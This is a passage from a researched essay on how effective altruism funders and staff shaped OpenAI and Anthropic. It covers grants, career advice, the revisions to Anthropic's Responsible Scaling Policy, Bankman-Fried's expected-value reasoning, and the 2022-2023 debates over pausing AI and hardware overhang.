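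The main text of the write-up does not discuss the danger of speeding up AI. Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work was on "advancing the state of the art" and expected that general support for it would probably be beneficial even without the partnership. It worried about accidents and misuse, and it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, though it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Its questions for later reviews included whether OpenAI still seemed likely to make progress towards transformative AI, which would have counted in favour of the partnership, but not whether the grant had made such AI arrive sooner. In 2012 Karnofsky had warned that the Singularity Institute would probably increase the risk of extinction, if it affected that risk at all, but Open Philanthropy did not assess whether the same was true of OpenAI.

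The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant in a January 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress "gives us less time to prepare" and that this was bad, but he thought it was only one consideration. He guessed that OpenAI cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that much of the grant was meant to secure a role in OpenAI's early decisions, not to boost the company, and he did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

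In the same interview he described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine of them "fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth was an enormous success. In the 2017 write-up, Open Philanthropy similarly said it would invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. That policy is sensible when a failed grant wastes only money. But a grant to a company building a dangerous technology can also leave everyone worse off than if the donor had done nothing, and one such failure could cancel the one success.

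### Can insiders make a dangerous company safer?

The case for gaining influence from inside an AI company has three premises: the company will exist whatever its critics do, people who care about safety can change it by joining, and the good they do for safety outweighs the harm of speeding up AI development. An outsider who accepts all three has a strong reason to join, because staying out would only change who takes part in the company's decisions. OpenAI's first five years are a fair test of each premise.

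OpenAI was fifteen months old when Open Philanthropy announced the grant, so it did not owe its existence to the money, but its prospects were much less certain. Musk had wanted to advertise $1 billion in funding, partly to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full, it supplied about a fifth of the total. The timing also mattered. In August 2017 the manager of Musk's money held back his usual $5 million a quarter, and Musk told him to keep doing so. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was half the yearly total of Musk's usual payments.

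Other backers might have provided the money instead. Microsoft had offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million in September 2016, and it invested in the company in 2019. But Musk wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", so its later success was far from obvious even to someone who knew it well. The donation is easier to defend if OpenAI was bound to become important, because the money then added little and the board seat was valuable. If OpenAI's success was in doubt, the donor was also helping to create the powerful company that the seat was meant to restrain.

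Some evidence supports the second premise. Amodei and Christiano built up safety research at OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months over fears of misuse. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to Karnofsky, since boards meet in private. Sutskever had foreseen a move away from openness a year before Karnofsky joined, so at least that general idea did not come from Karnofsky.

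The biggest decision of those years went against the people who wanted OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. In July 2017 Brockman outlined a path for OpenAI to become a for-profit company in 2018. That September Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk, relayed Altman's account that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. The account is second-hand, but Zilis wrote it down at the time and had no obvious reason to invent it. OpenAI kept its structure until 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

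Karnofsky faced the problem that a philanthropist has less leverage as a company's costs grow. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and a month later he wrote that OpenAI should "have the best AI results each year" and increase its spending on hardware exponentially. He thought the hardware for general AI would cost less than $10 billion. A donation on the scale of $30 million could not match that. OpenAI later said that its structure had to change "to attract the capital necessary for the mission". A board member could argue for more safety research within the plan to scale up, but slowing the plan down would have meant asking OpenAI to abandon its reason for existing, which was to compete with Google.

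Musk left OpenAI's board three years into the project and sued in 2024, alleging that the company had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026, the jury found that he had waited too long to sue. It did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had himself expressed doubt about that structure in December 2016, writing that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move".

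The third premise is the weakest. In *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao lists projects that began as AI safety work and brought OpenAI commercial success: scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve as its size, training data and computing power increase. They can help safety researchers foresee what the next model will be able to do, but executives can also use them to justify paying for it. Hao writes that many of the people most worried about AI came to feel that Altman had co-opted their work for the opposite of what they intended.

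Their work also made models more controllable, so the faster progress was not purely harmful. Nobody at OpenAI could measure the benefits or the harms then, and later numerical estimates of the effect of EA money and staff differ widely. But influence depends on people keeping their positions, whereas OpenAI kept the methods even after people left. Amodei left around the end of 2020 after disagreements over safety and over Altman's conduct, including what Amodei saw as a lack of transparency about the Microsoft deal. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021, and the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023 failed.

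Defenders of the third premise also reply that slower progress isn't always safer. Computing power keeps accumulating while researchers wait. If a breakthrough then comes late, developers can apply it at once on a huge stock of chips, and society faces a sudden jump instead of several years of manageable ones. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. OpenAI has made the related argument that releasing AI step by step gives everyone time to adapt. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes the general point seriously but observes that Altman's pursuit of large computing ventures undermines it in OpenAI's case. The overhang argument also works only if the chips would have piled up anyway, and OpenAI gave companies a reason to buy more chips by showing what large experiments could do.

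### 80,000 Hours and the replaceable engineer

Few people could buy a board seat, but programmers could seek influence by applying for jobs at AI laboratories. Hao describes how EA and AI safety forums encouraged readers to work at the leading laboratories, especially those that seemed short of safety watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a full review of whether people should take such jobs, which it substantially revised in August 2024.

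Some jobs at these companies are aimed directly at safety. The case for taking them is that a researcher inside has access to stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. For jobs that mainly make AI more powerful, people usually argue from replaceability, the idea that someone else would do the work if they didn't, and add that the job brings skills and contacts that might be useful for safety later.

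80,000 Hours published a similar argument from an anonymous adviser. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in 2021, so the adviser estimated that one more person doing capabilities work would add 1/6,000 to the total. The adviser expected the safety benefits of that person's training and position to be much larger. The adviser also thought that speeding up AI at that stage did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being in a better position later, but excluded large actors, such as funders and whole laboratories, from the argument.

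Dividing by those 6,000 people makes the effect look small, because most of them did not work on the largest models. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, so one more employee added about 1/55 to its workforce. Even if OpenAI then did only a tenth of the work at the frontier, that employee added about 1/550 to the total, roughly eleven times the adviser's figure.

80,000 Hours itself calls the replaceability argument weak. A company that offers someone a job has some reason to think they will do it better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they may also do more harm. High salaries and hurried hiring also suggest that companies are short of talent. The organisation adds that, under common-sense morality, people should avoid harmful work even when somebody else would do it.

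OpenAI's early emails support the objection. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised every founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers. He described Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, as one of the top two scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not have. Sutskever wrote in February 2016 that the missing ingredient for AI was powerful ideas, which "are produced by top people", and by July 2017 he thought OpenAI was held back by having too few smart people trying out ideas. Employers who think this way do not see their researchers as interchangeable. The objection is weaker for an ordinary engineer in 2026 than for one of the first fifty employees, but the early recruits had the most influence to gain and were the hardest to replace.

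80,000 Hours has become more cautious since its first review. In 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed among the advantages that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk. A copy from spring 2024, titled *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, still listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance, security and standards. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) then announced a revision, saying the events of the previous year had made them more concerned about working for such companies. The new text describes the struggle over Altman's dismissal, the departure of senior safety staff who reportedly never received the computing power they were promised, and agreements that stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI.

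80,000 Hours now advises against most jobs at frontier AI companies, from training larger models to sales and fundraising, unless the applicant has great trust in the leadership. It still recommends safety, security and some policy jobs. The revised advice says "some roles" where it used to say "many roles", and it no longer lists shaping the company as an advantage. Wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions, it says, "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to work there. 80,000 Hours discloses in a note that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, and that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

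## 2021 to 2022: Anthropic, FTX money and the safety-focused frontier company

### The split from OpenAI and the first investors

Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice president of safety and policy, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Members of the group had worked out scaling laws for AI and led the training of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that they disagreed with Altman on safety, specifically on how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. They also thought he told people whatever would win their agreement, which worried them far more in someone building AI than it would have in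 an ordinary executive.

Anthropic intended from the start to build powerful models. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first $124 million on 28 May 2021, Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

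SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported on 29 April that Sam Bankman-Fried had led a much larger second round, of $580 million. Anthropic listed two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, among the other investors, and said it had about 40 staff. FTX put in about $500 million, some 70% of everything Anthropic had raised by then, and received non-voting shares, which gave it a stake in the profits but no formal say in the company. Its investment was nearly 17 times what Open Philanthropy had paid for influence at OpenAI.

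Tallinn has since argued that investors like him had little effect on whether Anthropic got started. He says that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded the company from the beginning. He thinks the founders simply did not want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. His policy is to invest in AI companies and spend the proceeds on AI safety, because the returns let him give away more and he expects safety work to need more money if AI advances quickly.

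His account is more convincing for 2022 than for the spring of 2021, when few investors had seen how much money language models could make. Tallinn also acknowledges that investors with a reputation for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whom many rationalists respect, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of the company's plans.

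### Ties to effective altruism, and the denials

Anthropic's founders and early staff had close personal ties to EA. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps develop the written principles for Claude's behaviour, was the 67th signatory and had been married to William MacAskill. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky wrote on their 2017 wedding website that they were both excited about effective altruism. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. That year the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with significant powers over the company, were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

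All three have played down the connection. Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement, according to Curi and Caputo. Askell told WIRED in 2025 that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization". Daniela Amodei rejected the label for herself and told the magazine that she was no expert on EA and that the term seemed a bit outdated.

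Askell's remark could be true even if Anthropic employs many effective altruists, since most companies employ people whose beliefs are not company policy. People also leave movements, and after FTX collapsed, businesses had good reason to avoid the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei's claim to be no expert on EA is harder to accept, because she had publicly endorsed it and married a founder of GiveWell. But an evasive answer in 2025 is weak evidence about why she co-founded Anthropic in 2021. One Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist, more carefully described the company as much closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but much further from it than an actual EA organisation.

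People and money from the EA movement helped to build Anthropic, a frontier AI company, so it is EA-linked by any reasonable test. But those links do not show that EA's principles recommended building such a company, or that the founders built it for that reason. The argument the founders made is better evidence on both points.

### Why a company worried about AI would build it

Anthropic gave the fullest early statement of that argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), two years after its founding. The company observed that the computing power behind the largest models had been growing tenfold each year. Extrapolating from scaling laws, it thought AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It also said that nobody knew how to make such a system reliably behave well.

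Anthropic then argued that safety researchers need the largest models. Some dangers may appear only in systems with nearly human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to learn how each method changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected only experiments on large models to produce evidence strong enough to convince everybody else.

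This is true of some safety research but not all. When Anthropic raised money in 2022, it listed reverse-engineering the behaviour of *small* language models among its successes. Researchers who do need a large model might study one that another company built. Anthropic answered that safety also requires an organisation that can quickly put new research into real systems, which an outside group cannot do.

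The company also hoped to change how its competitors behaved. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, told Fortune (2025) that Anthropic saw "a race to the top" and was putting pressure on all the labs to improve AI safely. A careful company that sells a good product can show that safeguards are affordable, and customers, employees and governments can then demand them from all AI companies.

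Finally, Anthropic argued that staying out would leave the field to people who cared less about safety. In its 2026 safety policy, quoted by PC Gamer, it warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karnofsky goes further in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks many AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, so he rejects the common idea that they are stuck in a race they would all like to leave, and expects that little would change if the safety-minded people withdrew.

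Karnofsky's view makes joining the race easier to justify, because competitors who are indifferent to the risks would not slow down if Anthropic left. But it also gives less reason to expect a race to the top, since those competitors have little reason to copy Anthropic's safeguards unless customers or the law force them to.

Anthropic's case for being a safety-focused frontier company is an EA-style argument. Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge long before Anthropic existed, so he probably made the argument sincerely, at least at first.

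### The objections

The most direct objection to founding Anthropic is that another competitor makes everyone hurry. The people who had built GPT-3 worked at one company before 2021 and at two afterwards, and OpenAI could hire replacements for those who left. Each company could then lose customers, staff and investors to the other if it waited.

The other main objection is that a company which needs to sell AI will gradually give up its restraint. Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher, complained in his notes on *Core views* that it hardly mentioned anybody's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist needed much more support. He also found no explanation of how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories, or why those laboratories would pay attention to its safety work.

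*Core views* acknowledges that research done for safety could speed up dangerous technology, and calls the choice "a balancing act". The company said it generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to accelerate progress. It also promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if safety standards could be met, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them.

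Anthropic's plan for the worst case is less convincing. The company considered it possible that nobody can control an AI much more intelligent than people. If so, it would try to provide evidence of this and warn others, and it might try to halt AI progress. But it also warned that the worst case might look like the most hopeful one until very powerful systems existed. A company that builds frontier models to find out whether they can be controlled might therefore not learn that one is uncontrollable until after building it.

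### What Anthropic did about the frontier

The best evidence of Anthropic's restraint dates from its second year. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic deployed Claude only when, by its own account, the gap between its model and the public state of the art had narrowed. With an earlier launch, it might have reached the public before OpenAI, so it probably gave up a great deal by waiting.

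Some people believed that this restraint would continue. After talking to Dario Amodei, Moskovitz had the impression that Anthropic had committed not to meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that the company would study the best models it could build but release only the second-best. Others who followed the company closely remembered a vaguer intention to think carefully about each release. In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as setting new industry benchmarks.

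Anthropic's defenders replied that Claude 3 was only slightly better than the year-old GPT-4, and that OpenAI was surely preparing something stronger. That is a fair point about how much the launch accelerated AI, but it doesn't explain why an early investor believed in a commitment that the company never published. Either Amodei changed his mind, or he described his plans so vaguely that people who wanted restraint thought he had promised it.

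Anthropic made its public commitment in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The policy arranged these safeguards in levels, so that a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stronger protection against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not provide that protection in time, it would pause.

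The policy did influence other companies, which supports the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. They also note that California, New York and the European Union drew on such frameworks for their rules. Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025 and developed filters to block dangerous biological and chemical content.

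But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions in two and a half years, and the company loosened some of its promises. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, but it applied the third without publishing a definition of the fourth. The original policy let it relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

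The third version, of 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies could not establish whether they were dangerous. It also said that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The company now recommends those measures for the whole industry and unilaterally commits only to a more modest set. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

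Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said "We didn't really feel, with the rapid advance of AI, that it made sense" to make unilateral commitments when competitors were racing ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he credited it for admitting this openly instead of quietly breaking them later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. They also thought the old policy created a perverse incentive, because a company that must stop when a model becomes dangerous has a reason to avoid finding the danger.

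These are good reasons to prefer an honest policy to an unrealistic one, but they also cast doubt on the original argument for Anthropic. The founders thought a careful company should not leave the frontier to careless ones. Pausing while others continued would do that, so the promise to pause conflicted with the company's purpose and was likely to last only until it put the company at a serious disadvantage. Critics had predicted that commercial pressure would erode the company's restraint. Anthropic gives a strategic reason rather than a commercial one, but outsiders can hardly tell the two apart, because a company that must stay at the frontier for safety needs the same revenue and speed as one that wants to be there for profit.

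The norms that spread from Anthropic to other companies and into law mostly require developers to assess risks, apply some safeguards and publish what they do. These measures are useful, and much less burdensome for developers than stopping development.

### Bankman-Fried and unlimited expected value

Bankman-Fried's money reached AI safety through grants as well as through Anthropic. At the start of 2022 he announced the FTX Future Fund, which would give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion that year. Hao cites estimates that spending on EA-backed AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, largely because of Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. The average over the previous seven years had been less than half that.

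He credited MacAskill with persuading him to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating the money. *Gods and Demons* sets out the arithmetic from MacAskill's 2013 paper. Someone who gets rich might pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the donor would otherwise have joined, and so do 20 times as much good. If half of the good the donor would have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway, the advantage doubles to 40 times. Hao calls the inputs arbitrary. As she presents it, the calculation also leaves out any harm done while getting rich, even though the paper was defending morally ambiguous jobs.

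Bankman-Fried took this kind of reasoning further than most effective altruists. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing double or nothing.

Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who cares only about expected value should always play again. After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or about one in 840. Nearly all the expected value lies in the case where the player wins every time and has 1,024 Earths. If the player never stops, the chance of losing everything approaches 100%.

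FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had spent customers' deposits on investments and donations, among other things, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into that view. Her testimony is the most direct evidence that expected-value reasoning contributed to the crime. But shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed with the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front, and people with no such philosophy also commit fraud.

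MacAskill responded within days that EA had emphasised honesty and common-sense moral limits for years, and that Bankman-Fried had not listened if he had misused customers' money. He pointed to passages in his own book against doing harm to achieve a good outcome. The Future Fund's staff resigned together. Karnofsky had warned that September, before the fraud became public, that maximising any one idea of the good is dangerous and that EA relied on its members' moderation to keep it safe.

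The leaders were right that their published principles forbade fraud. But their reply did not explain why a movement devoted to careful evaluation had given so much prominence to a donor who said in public that he would repeatedly gamble the Earth. The reply was also mostly about honesty, and Cowen's game involves no dishonesty. Playing it is wrong because one person stakes everybody else's lives without asking them. The same objection applies to a company that accepts some chance of catastrophe because it expects its AI to do more good than harm, even if it never deceives anyone.

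### The 2022 argument about slowing down

Three months before FTX fell, Scott Alexander asked why people who feared AI were so friendly with the people building it. His *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022) imagines oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties, until Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, since its advocates had started the best AI companies, and rationalists and effective altruists had supplied most of Anthropic's $580 million. He also thought that creating OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind.

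Alexander nevertheless called the case for breaking the alliance with the companies "pretty slim". He argued that a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt the companies that could be shamed, which he took to be OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. The companies also paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and a hostile movement might lose the goodwill of the researchers it needed to recruit.

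Alexander admitted that he had invented the dates, and the answer depends on them. Suppose a careful company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in 2040, and a careless one would have a 30% chance using the same safety methods. Waiting until 2044 for the careless company is worse unless four more years of research reduce its risk by at least a third. Alexander also raised the possibility of a thirty-year delay, which would give research far more time to make up the difference.

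Gebru, who had co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, attacked the alliance from outside in a WIRED essay published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. Journalists were then covering Bankman-Fried, and she thought they were missing a more important story, which was that EA was now driving the research agenda of AI, and with it the race that she accused the movement of creating. She described the movement as overwhelmingly white and male, and based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She was concerned with the harm that large AI systems were already doing, especially to marginalised people, and regarded the pursuit of a safe general intelligence as part of the problem.

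Alexander had already conceded much of Gebru's factual case about who founded and funded the companies. But he believed that superintelligence was coming and that it mattered greatly who built it, while Gebru thought this belief was one reason for the race. Her charge is well supported for Anthropic, whose founders said they worked on powerful AI because they expected it to arrive. It is too broad for the whole AI industry, since Google and Facebook had commercial reasons to do such research and did not need encouragement from EA.

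On 22 December, Katja Grace, who led the research group AI Impacts, answered Alexander from within the AI safety community in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She had noticed that her colleagues would spend years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. She thought they were applying different standards to the two tasks. Avoiding speeding AI up was already a popular aim among them, but actively slowing it was close to taboo.

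Grace argued that even valuable technologies can be stopped. The United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Governments and scientists have also held back human cloning, nuclear energy and genetic engineering. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

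Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would work for AI, because cloning a person brings a country little military or commercial advantage. However, she did not think slowing AI required every government to sign a treaty and keep to it against its own interests. If a machine is likely to kill the people who build it, building it is against their interests, and they need only understand this to stop. She also suggested many smaller steps, such as persuading researchers to change fields, agreeing in advance when to halt certain experiments, and limiting the supply of computing power.

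Grace also suspected that some people resisted for personal reasons. Some, she thought, hoped to live to see the utopia themselves, which is the person-affecting reason for haste that Bostrom had described. Others enjoyed the intellectual project or did not want a conflict with their friends at the companies. She had been arguing about this for months, and it seemed to her that the people she talked to were moving towards her view.

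## 2023 to 2024: calls for a pause, the OpenAI board and the accelerationists

After OpenAI released ChatGPT, people who feared AI could no longer put off deciding what they wanted AI companies to do. Within four months, Microsoft had built an OpenAI model into its search engine, Google had launched a rival chatbot and Anthropic had released Claude. Journalists and legislators began to ask about slowing AI down, an idea Grace's colleagues had treated as almost taboo.

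In February 2023, OpenAI promised in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to "operate as if these risks are existential" but also to keep releasing stronger models step by step. It added that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit the growth of their computing power. Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company that keeps pumping while planning to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future.

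### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They quoted OpenAI's remark about limiting computing power and answered, "That point is now." They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

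The institute is EA-linked, since Jaan Tallinn co-founded it and Open Philanthropy helped fund its early research grants. But many signatories came from outside the movement. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first week, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company made image-generating AI. The total later passed 31,000. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter appeared, so his signature is poor evidence that he wanted to stop.

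Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were far too modest. The letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the harms of large language models, and they complained that it used their work to support fears about imaginary future minds.

No major company paused. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the EA Forum about whether anyone should pause. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander (2023) reports that the organisers could not find a participant to defend the six-month pause, although several had signed the letter. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

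The participants supported a wide range of measures. Some wanted the leading laboratories to keep developing AI until just before it became dangerous, then pause for as long as their lead allowed. Under this plan, if the West were two years ahead of China, it could spend almost two years on safety research and still finish first. David Manheim wanted governments to set up a regulator that would hold back large new models until their makers showed they were safe. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wanted a total stop. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco, thought effective altruists had spent too long cultivating companies and officials when most voters already disliked AI.

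That October, in *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if companies built AI that powerful soon and in the current way (Karnofsky, 2023). If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause on stronger models, on the chips for training them and on research that makes training more efficient. But he did not campaign for a pause, because he feared that campaigners would get only a partial one, with some countries left out or research on better methods continuing. He instead backed responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's, because he thought people who disagreed about the size of the risk could all accept a promise to pause under certain conditions.

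Karnofsky disclosed that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, and a reader asked how much this had influenced his choice. Outsiders can't know, but his argument also appealed to people with no such ties. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, argued on political grounds against campaigning for a pause. But Karnofsky's compromise depended on companies keeping their promises, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in 2026.

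### The overhang argument

Many opponents of a pause also feared AI. They worried mainly that a pause would create a hardware overhang. During a ban on large training runs, engineers could still design better chips and factories could still make them, so companies could use all the new computing power at once when the ban ended. Researchers would then have less time to find the faults in each generation of models before the next arrived.

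Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, quantified this. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Belrose also argued, as Anthropic had, that safety research needs strong models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and Belrose considered their theories from that period mostly useless or misleading.

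By Belrose's figures, the same money would have bought only about 15% more computing after the six-month pause proposed in the letter, and only 1.7 times as much after two years. A large jump after a short pause would have to come mainly from companies suddenly spending far more, or from better training methods that researchers had worked out during the pause.

The effect of a pause depends more on how much companies could catch up afterwards than on how many chips exist. Suppose the largest training run grows tenfold each year and AI becomes dangerous when that run reaches 1,000 times today's size. Without a pause, AI becomes dangerous in three years. A two-year pause prevents a hundredfold increase, and the table shows what happens if companies recover all, some or none of that growth as soon as the pause ends.

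| Scenario | AI becomes dangerous after | Time spent with models stronger than today's |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 3 years | 3 years |
| Pause, then a hundredfold jump | 3 years | 1 year |
| Pause, then a tenfold jump | 4 years | 2 years |
| Pause, then no jump | 5 years | 3 years |

With a full catch-up, the pause delays nothing and researchers lose two of their three years with stronger models. With no catch-up, everyone gets two more years without any loss of safety research. In the middle case, the world gains a year to write laws and improve security, but researchers lose a year of experiments. Someone who thinks governments are the bottleneck should welcome that trade, unlike someone who thinks safety depends mainly on studying strong models, who should dislike it.

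AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives several reasons to expect that AI progress would not fully catch up after a pause. Engineers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and companies use the revenue from one model to pay for the next. Impressive models also attract investors and staff. A pause would interrupt all of this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that projects take longer to prepare with each tenfold increase in computing, so a company could not jump several steps ahead on the day a ban ended. Chip makers might also invest less if their biggest customers could not train larger models. AI Impacts calls the general claim that slowing AI causes a faster jump later "far too strong", but concludes that suddenly ending a cap on training could still cause one.

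In the comments on Belrose's essay, Manheim objected that nobody in the debate was proposing a temporary ban followed by no limits. He wanted permanent international rules, and restrictions on the most dangerous models until those rules were in place. Belrose replied that too few countries would join, and that if a global ban did work, the powers needed to enforce it would carry a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny. Manheim answered that neither the treaties limiting nuclear weapons nor the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, had produced a world dictatorship. Alexander also thought the fear of dictatorship was silly. But he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would be dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50%. He therefore favoured short, carefully planned pauses and was wary of a permanent ban.

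In February 2023 Sam Altman used the overhang argument to justify moving quickly, writing that building AGI sooner was more likely to lead to a slow, manageable transition "due to less of a compute overhang". A year later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* points out that this would enlarge the overhang he had warned about. He may have changed his mind, and the sum was never realistic. But he ignored the argument when it favoured making fewer chips, as one would expect if he had only borrowed it to justify speed.

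### EA-funded fellows in Washington

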